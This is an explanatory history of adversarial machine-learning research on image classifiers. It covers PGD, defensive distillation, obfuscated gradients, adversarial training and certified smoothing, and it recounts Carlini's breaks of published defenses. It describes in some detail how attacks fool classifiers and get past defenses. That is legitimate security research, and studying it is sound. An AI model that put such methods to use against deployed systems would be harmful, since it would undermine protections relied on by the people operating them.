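# Nicholas Carlini's view that a decade of adversarial robustness research made little progress

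## The problem of small perturbations and the first broken defenses, 2013–2018

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, argues that a decade of work on adversarial robustness achieved very little. Researchers in this field try to build machine-learning models that stay correct when someone tampers with their inputs. In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said they had written over nine thousand papers in ten years but made "very limited progress" on the narrow task of getting an image classifier to give the right answer after an attacker has slightly changed the pixels. Carlini offered this history as a warning to the audience, who worked on AI alignment.

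Carlini finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, then spent seven years at Google Brain and Google DeepMind. In the post *Career Update* (2025), Carlini announced a move to Anthropic. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, the host asked whether Carlini had published more attacks on defenses than the rest of the field combined. Carlini thought this was probably true for one domain, defenses of image classifiers against adversarial examples, counting every paper Carlini co-authored. Much of the evidence for Carlini's view that the field made little progress therefore comes from Carlini's own work.

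### What an adversarial example is

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). It puzzled them because a network that does well on new images should not fail on images that look the same as the ones it gets right. They tentatively suggested that such inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every number on the line. In the 2024 talk, Carlini illustrates the effect with a photograph that a model labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the model labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Carlini grants that this particular mistake poses no danger to anyone.

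Write an image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and color, and let c(x) be the classifier's label for it. If c(x) is correct, an adversarial example is a second image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c(x)

for some small ε. Most of the work in this history measures the distance with the max-norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A max-norm bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, about 3% of the range, and puts no limit on how many values move. Other papers count the changed pixels (the L0 distance) or use ordinary Euclidean length (L2).

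The bound limits what the attacker may change. A threat model specifies both that limit and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and compute its gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the threat model.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes two ways of measuring robustness. Researchers can prove a lower bound, which is hard, or build attacks, which give only an upper bound. If the attack is weak, the upper bound may be worthless. A published robust accuracy can therefore fall as soon as somebody thinks of a better attack, and most of the events below are falls of this kind.

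### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates the argument in formulas. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under a max-norm bound of ε, the score rises most when η = ε·sign(w), which moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the score.

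If a model gives each of 1,000 pixels a weight of 0.01, shifting one pixel by 8/255 changes the score by only about 0.0003. Shifting every pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the score changes it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.31, which is enough to flip the label if the model was choosing between two labels by a margin of 0.2. Random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only about 0.01, because most of the shifts cancel out. The gap widens with larger images, since the directed change grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the random change grows only with its square root. This is why a classifier can label noisy images correctly and still fail on a perturbation no larger than the noise.

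Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for small changes to many pixels to add up to a large change in the output. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) with respect to the image, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step.

### Projected gradient descent

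Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work around this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, α for the step size, and Π for the projection that gives the method its name.

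1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every pixel value this gives the direction that makes the answer worse.
3. Move every value by α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and keep it a valid pixel value.
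5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 (out of 255) and the step size to 2, and ran 20 steps for their hardest test. Twenty steps of 2 could change a pixel value by as much as 40, so clipping is needed to keep the change within 8. To check whether the starting point matters, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

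In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to increase the loss, so it can reuse nearly all of the training code. As a security researcher, Carlini found this surprising because nobody can run gradient descent on ordinary software, such as a compiled C++ program, to find its bugs, and people have to look for them one by one.

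Carlini says in the same talk that testing a defense this way was easy in principle but turned out to be really hard in practice. It is hard because the attack needs a *useful* gradient, and a defense can spoil the gradient without removing any adversarial examples.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed one of the most promising early defenses. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 before using the second network. Papernot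 and colleagues reported that an attack's success rate on one network dropped from 95% to under 0.5%, which they attributed to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

The tiny gradients explained why attacks failed, but they had little to do with robustness. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and his doctoral adviser, David Wagner, traced the effect to numerical rounding. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On a network for handwritten digits, the logits of an image had an average total size of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. With T back at 1, these large logits make the softmax output a probability so close to 1 for the chosen class that the other probabilities and the gradient round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

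Carlini and Wagner repaired the existing attack by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T again before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded against distilled networks 96.4% of the time, up from 0.45%, and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network. They admit that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation improved security.

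That same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding, because a defense can stop several attacks and still fail against another. Carlini and Wagner found that this one-step attack kept failing even after they divided the logits by T, and wrote that they could not explain why.

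Their longer paper, on evaluating robustness, came out in August 2016 and appeared at a leading security conference in 2017. In it Carlini and Wagner stopped patching other people's attacks and wrote the search as a plain optimization problem: find the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. Once t has the largest logit, f drops to zero or below. Because f uses the logits directly, a saturated softmax no longer matters. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. A larger κ requires the model to make the mistake with more confidence. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. The worst was cross-entropy loss, which earlier papers had mostly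 recommended, and it produced perturbations three times as large as the best version did.

The attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks, under all three distances. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success rate on digits from 91% to 0.5%, but it did not change how far the new attack had to move an image. On CIFAR-10, distillation did raise the average L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60, but Carlini and Wagner called its value marginal. They then broke distillation a second way, without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and fed them to the distilled one, and at κ = 40 all of them fooled it. They asked future defenders to run both tests.

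The first conference to consider the paper rejected it, and reviewers found "no real insights" in it. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022), Carlini is most pleased that the paper was right to insist on gradient descent. The trend before it was toward bespoke attacks with clever rules for choosing pixels, which fooled undefended networks but were exceptionally hard to adapt to defended ones. Carlini also credits the paper with helping to make the three distances standard, but now considers its attack too complicated. The attack ran 10,000 steps of a sophisticated optimizer inside twenty rounds of search, and each refinement added about 5%. PGD, which dropped the refinements, won out over it. Carlini also regrets not having said that real attackers often don't need to keep their changes small.

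### Gradient masking at ICLR 2018

Defenders partly took the advice. They began routinely testing against iterative gradient attacks, and a new set of defenses appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defenses at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. In the accompanying talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR, nine of which claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. They broke six of the nine completely and one partly, using attacks that stayed within the threat model each defense's creators had chosen.

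All seven relied on gradient masking, which made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. The paper uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense makes the masking unavoidable, and it describes three kinds.

Shattered gradients come from a step that has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero or undefined.

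Stochastic gradients come from randomness when the model runs. One defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The researchers who proposed the defense had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

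Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as when a defense repeatedly runs a second network to clean the image before classifying it. The attacker can sometimes avoid the chain by searching only among images that the cleaning step would not change.

Athalye and colleagues used a substitution they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation against shattered gradients and some of the long chains. In a typical case, a defense puts a cleaning step g in front of a classifier f, so the model computes f(g(x)), and g has no derivative. Because g only cleans up the image, g(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the real g in the forward pass, but in the backward pass treats g as the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This means the attacker uses the gradient of f at g(x) as the gradient for x. Each step is slightly off, but over many steps the directions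 are good enough to reach an adversarial example. When g(x) is not close to x, the attacker can use any smooth function that approximates g, such as a ramp in place of thermometer encoding's step function. The substitution should be made only in the backward pass. When the smooth function was used in both passes, the attack on one defense failed entirely, and the attack on thermometer encoding was many times weaker.

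The table lists six of the nine defenses. The perturbation limits differ between rows, so values are best compared within a row. Three entries use adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The first of these also uses thermometer encoding.

| Defense | Images | Accuracy under attack, authors' test | Accuracy under attack, Athalye and colleagues |
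| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (JPEG compression, quilting and others) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

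Some warning signs were already in the defenders' own results. The thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from a different model. The white-box figure should have been the lower of the two, because an attacker who sees the weights can also use any attack that doesn't need them. The higher figure meant that the white-box attack was missing adversarial examples that existed. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and attacks that fail on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

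Athalye and colleagues said in their slides that most of the papers made a serious effort at evaluation and gave it about half their length, so carelessness does not explain these failures well. They recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense with full knowledge of how it works, and described the purpose of an evaluation as trying, and failing, to show that the defense is wrong. Defenses kept failing after this advice, and in 2020 Carlini and co-authors broke thirteen more.

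### Adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD, the defense of Mądry and colleagues, was the exception that mattered most. The slides say of it, "We were not able to break it at all." Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples in 2014. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a min-max problem, in which the defender chooses weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

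where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model sees the perturbed images in place of the originals. On CIFAR-10 each training step ran seven steps of PGD on the images and then updated the weights on the result. A classic theorem in optimization, Danskin's, says that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for the outer problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily anyway.

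The strength of the inner attack was critical. When Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method at the full perturbation size, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that method produces and had no robustness to PGD. Larger networks also did better when trained against PGD, whereas small ones could end up predicting the same class for every image.

The best CIFAR-10 model got 87.3% of unaltered images right and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same wide network got 95.2% of unaltered images right, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. On handwritten digits, where a bound of 0.3 allowed much larger changes, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%.

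I think adversarial training survived because it doesn't interfere with the gradient. The model is a normal differentiable network, so PGD works on it as it should, and the reported accuracy already includes the damage PGD does. By contrast, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training left the model at 30% accuracy, well below adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

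Adversarial training was still a limited success. Athalye and colleagues noted that others had found it difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on max-norm perturbations gave only limited protection under other distances. Mądry and colleagues called their own CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", though they expected larger networks to improve it and thought secure neural networks were "within reach". In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that adversarially trained models usually reach a robust accuracy of 50%, 60% or maybe 70%, which is much better than zero, but at 70% an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 76%. At the 45.8% robust accuracy of 2017, two attempts give a 79% chance.

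## Why Carlini thought defenses kept failing, 2019–2022

After the ICLR 2018 study, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to how researchers should test their own defenses. Its nine authors included Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry, who had all worked on defenses themselves.

They ask defenders to start from a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that doesn't specify these. They repeat the 2018 advice to test with adaptive attacks. The assumption that the attacker knows how the defense works comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. They also ask defenders to release their code and trained models. In the ICLR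 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

The guide also has a checklist for catching weak attacks. It includes the warning signs from the 2018 study and adds others, such as a change in results when the number of attack steps is doubled. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item, and adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defenses known, fails at least one.

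### Image generation and cryptography

In the 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared robustness research with image generation, a field that had started at about the same time. Image generation had gone from the first generative adversarial networks in 2014 to a much better system in 2017. Robustness research had taken from 2013 to 2019 to make a change that Carlini called "less impressive". Carlini then listed defenses from six conferences between 2016 and 2018. Attacks had broken some or all of the listed defenses from each conference.

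Carlini proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn rather than how much robustness they gain. By that measure, the early failures were useful because researchers learned from them about gradient masking, the choice of what an attack should optimize, and adversarial examples that transfer between models. For 2019, he listed only question marks. In the talk, he blamed "cargo cult evaluations", in which researchers go through the motions of a security test.

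That August, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) compared the field with older branches of security by the attacker's chance of success, a comparison he credits to the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers promise to hold that chance to 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a cipher broken if somebody achieves 2⁻¹²⁷. In systems security the promise is 2⁻³², about one in four billion, and a system counts as broken at 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. In machine learning the promise is 2⁻¹, or one in two, and a defense counts as broken at 2⁰, when the attack always succeeds.

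The break doubles the attacker's chance of success in both cryptography and machine learning. But the broken cipher still stops every practical attack, while a machine-learning defense fails half the time even when it does everything its designers promised.

Carlini gave a second reason for doubting that the field had reached the stage of cryptography in the 1990s, and illustrated it with altered images that were all at an L2 distance of 75 from an original. He presumably meant that L2 distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. He concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". Before Claude Shannon defined secrecy mathematically in the 1940s, cryptographers had no agreed definition of a secure cipher. The analogy is limited because cryptographers design the function they want to protect, while an image classifier has to match human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula.

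### Thirteen more broken defenses

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether the advice had worked. They attacked thirteen defenses recently published at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke all of them. Ten of the thirteen papers already included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third of the defenses in the 2018 study and almost none in 2017. The attackers needed no new techniques this time, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

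One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. In the version Tramèr and colleagues attacked, one output in ten is kept. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useless. The designers intended this gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defense because its success would have contradicted the 2018 finding that gradient masking does not work.

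The designers had reported a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, with a max-norm bound of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They plotted the loss close to an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient computed on one stretch gives the attacker no information about the loss past the next jump.

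They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider neighborhood. At each step they sampled 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and averaged the results. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives a network of the same design more than 40%, so adding the defense removed nearly all of that robustness.

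Other failures were more mundane. The designers of one defense, an ensemble of several networks, reported 48.4% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.01, but had stopped their attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different type of attack brought it to zero.

A broken defense can still retain some accuracy under attack. One that blends each image with random others fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly what its underlying network achieved without it (42.5%). The better version of another defense, which trains a separate detector for each class, fell from 55% to 37%, below ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues had expected that defense to survive, and they doubted that a better attack would lower its accuracy much further.

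The attackers broke all thirteen defenses they studied, but they had chosen the thirteen themselves. They looked for defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea, and kept only one where they thought two would fail in the same situations, so the selection depended partly on their guesses about how defenses would fail. They say they reported every defense they selected, whatever the result, and twelve of the thirteen teams of defenders confirmed the findings. Even if the thirteen had been chosen at random, breaking all of them would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about a fifth of all defenses being sound.

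The study therefore does not establish what share of published defenses work, but it shows that acceptance at a leading conference was poor evidence of robustness, even when a defense's developers had tested it with an adaptive attack.

### Three causes

In a blog post that February, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably" but was disappointed. Evaluations had improved, because people now at least tried to break their own defenses. But he says the defenses all failed in the same way as before, by making gradient descent hard, even though their designers had argued at length that they did not do this. This claim goes further than the joint paper, in which he and his coauthors found no sign of gradient masking in the defense with a detector for each class and instead blamed a poorly chosen attack objective.

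Carlini gives three causes in the post. The first is that evaluation is difficult, especially for people who come from machine learning and are not used to thinking like an attacker. The second is a shortage of qualified reviewers. The latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred defense papers, so a few were bound to reach only reviewers who could not judge the evaluation. The third is that researchers have little incentive to break their own defenses. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences don't accept negative results. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately doing a bad evaluation, but he thinks people with limited time won't spend it on an experiment that will at best get their paper rejected.

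The thirteen case studies directly support the first cause, since they document attacks with too few steps or the wrong objective. The post bases the other two explanations, reviewers and incentives, on Carlini's experience and gives no data. Both are plausible and, unlike the first, would explain why the same mistakes continued after a detailed guide to avoiding them appeared.

Carlini also asked reviewers to accept papers with narrower threat models. Carlini thought a defense paper had to claim high accuracy in every threat model to get into a conference, and that basically any paper claiming this was wrong. Conferences rejected good papers that made more restricted claims. Carlini preferred an incremental result done well to a "groundbreaking" one that was clearly incorrect, but admitted having no solution to the wider problem.

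### The 2022 "crisis" talk and certified defenses

By 2022 the contrast with image generation had grown. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* showed a generated picture of a corgi in sunglasses riding a bike in Times Square, followed by the state of robustness research, with a sad face. Carlini argued that difficulty alone could not explain the gap, because cryptography is hard too. Cryptographers had taken less than six years to arrive at AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, which Carlini called "basically perfect". Robustness researchers had worked for more than six years and were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

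Carlini said the field had obviously still made some progress. Researchers now knew how to evaluate a defense really well, if they tried hard. Carlini was most surprised by the certified robustness achieved on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer, so a better attack cannot lower its score.

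The method behind this result is randomized smoothing. Take any classifier f and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image x many times. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be the probability of that label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that, if p is above one half, no change to x with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

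can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

A geometric picture explains the formula. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and 90% of the cloud lies in the region where f gives the top label. In the worst case for the defender, that region has a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's center. To tie the vote, an attacker must then move the center to that boundary, a distance of 0.64. In practice, the defender estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence.

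Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so earlier work had put a custom-built denoiser in front of the classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. They add noise to the image, find the diffusion stage with the same amount of noise, remove the noise in a single pass, and give the result to a standard classifier. They do this 10,000 times for each ImageNet picture. A single pass worked better than the usual gradual process, which produced sharper pictures but invented details that misled the classifier.

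They trained no new models, and they write that the method needs "no new technical ideas". The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under any perturbation up to each radius.

| L2 radius | Diffusion denoiser | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
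| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

The gain is large at small radii but disappears at larger ones. A larger radius requires more noise, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model then starts to add features of the wrong class. More noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 82.8% at the setting that produced the 71.1% to 60.0% at the setting that produced the 13.1%. They report that denoising and classifying one image takes 1.5 seconds, so 10,000 noisy copies take about four hours on one processor.

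A radius of 0.5 is also very small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a third of a single step out of 255. By comparison, a perturbation that uses the whole of an 8/255 max-norm bound has an L2 length of about 12. Still, undefended classifiers often drop to nearly zero accuracy at a radius of 0.5, so the guarantee is worth having. The 2019 guide also notes that such proofs cover particular images and don't guarantee anything about the next image the system will see.

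Carlini presented the result as a contest between six years of research on training robust networks and one diffusion model. This is a little unfair to the researchers, since the guarantee itself came from robustness research. But the jump from 57% to 71% came from better image generators and classifiers that other people had built for other purposes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) has since reported a new best for this family of methods, achieved with specialized training on the cases where the mismatch in the classifier's inputs does the most harm.

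### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

All of these results assume an attacker who makes only small changes to pixels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. The favorite example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it.

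Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a norm bound covers few of the changes an attacker could make. They took the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its max-norm bound of 0.3, and changed only the background pixels, without limit. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. They also fooled the classifier by drawing a random line across the image, which took a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the model. They added that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that lower ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training does, make this attack easier.

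Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed in part, arguing that ordinary test error is not the right measure for security either, because attackers care whether errors are easy to find and repeat. Goodfellow also argued that work on small perturbations could still be useful basic research. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm bound as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to harder ones, but so far it had not.

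Carlini grants much of this. The 2019 guide calls the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and notes that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. In the "crisis" talk, Carlini asked, "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defenses on practical systems, where "we still have a chance!" In the August 2022 post about the 2016 paper with Wagner, Carlini added that an attacker may even invent a new input, and that the field still lacked a much better way to measure distance.

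That July, Carlini had helped organize a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, where participants considered which attacks actually occur. *Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, includes Kathrin Grosse's summary of interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139 people. These found real cases of attackers fooling deployed models, but such attacks did not yet seem frequent.

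Carlini defends work on the toy problem because he thinks solving it is necessary, though not sufficient. In the guide, he and his colleagues argue that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic threat models too, because an attacker with more freedom can still choose a small change. They also argue that worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

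The argument is sound when a realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded one can, such as upload an exact image file to a model whose weights are public. It is weaker for the stop sign, because the attacker cannot set individual pixels in the car's camera and may know nothing about the model. A classifier in that setting could fail the toy problem and still be safe from every attack that is actually possible.

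## Refuted papers and slow gains on the standard benchmark, 2023–2024

Four years after Carlini complained about reviewing, leading conferences were still accepting broken defenses. In his May 2024 post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he criticized two that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, had accepted, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. Both papers reported results that no classifier could achieve. By then Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones.

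### Impossible results

The 2024 defense paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, under a max-norm bound of 0.5, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to half the range from black (0) to white (1). Most work on MNIST uses a bound of 0.3.

Carlini's proof that 60% is impossible needs only one picture, a square in which every pixel has the gray value 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from that gray:

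|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every v from 0 to 1

An attacker can therefore turn any digit into the gray square and stay within the bound. Once every test image is the same, no classifier can tell them apart, however it was trained. The ten digits are about equally common, so any answer will be right about 10% of the time. A measured accuracy of 60% means the attack missed adversarial examples that certainly exist. The 2019 guide that Carlini wrote with Athalye and others had already pointed this out.

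The designers also reported that their model was more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). They explained that their method filters out noise, and filters harder when there is more of it. Carlini replied that an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be higher than 83%.

The errors were easy to spot. In a short paper on the same defense, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini gave GPT-4 the guide's checklist and screenshots of the relevant results, and asked it for one worrying thing about each. GPT-4 found both problems.

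The 2023 paper, on a defense named AI-Guardian, had a stranger error. It reported that attacks with a perturbation of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, although a bound of 1 already lets the attacker replace any image with any other.

### The Sabre case

The 2024 defense was Sabre, which cleans up an input and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras, who proposed it, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, at a perturbation bound of 8/255. In his paper, Carlini traces Sabre through four versions of its code.

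1. Diallo and Patras had tested the first version with the substitution that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised for steps that have no derivative. Sabre's cleaning step did have one, so the substitution replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed it by editing one line, and accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST (at 0.3) and CIFAR-10. Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result but said that the released code was incomplete.
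2. The second version rounded the pixel values first, to either 0 or 1 on MNIST. The published paper did not mention rounding, and Diallo and Patras said it was not an important detail. They had written a rounding function with a gradient, but the gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini added the substitution around this function, again in one line, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with a published 13% for rounding alone. Diallo and Patras replied that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment.
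3. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks for details of this adjustment, appealed to the conference chairs, and then published the post. Later that month Diallo and Patras released a third version, with about 300 changed lines. It rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and the defense appeared to be 90% accurate. Carlini disabled the rounding line during the attack and restored it for the final test. Accuracy was 0%.
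4. In June they removed all the rounding and said that this version matched the original experiments. Their own attack now *raised* accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, so that it moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Carlini's paper includes a reply from Diallo and Patras to its criticism of their evaluation. They granted that the gray-square argument was "theoretically sound" but said a given attack might not find such a perturbation. This is true, but it means their figure measured the weakness of the attack. They also took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. This would explain how they could claim robustness to adaptive attacks without trying one in the usual sense.

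In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a recording of a similar break. The defense, which Carlini did not name, had also appeared at S&P that year. Its model classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its designers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on the sample shown. Carlini changed one character to reverse the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

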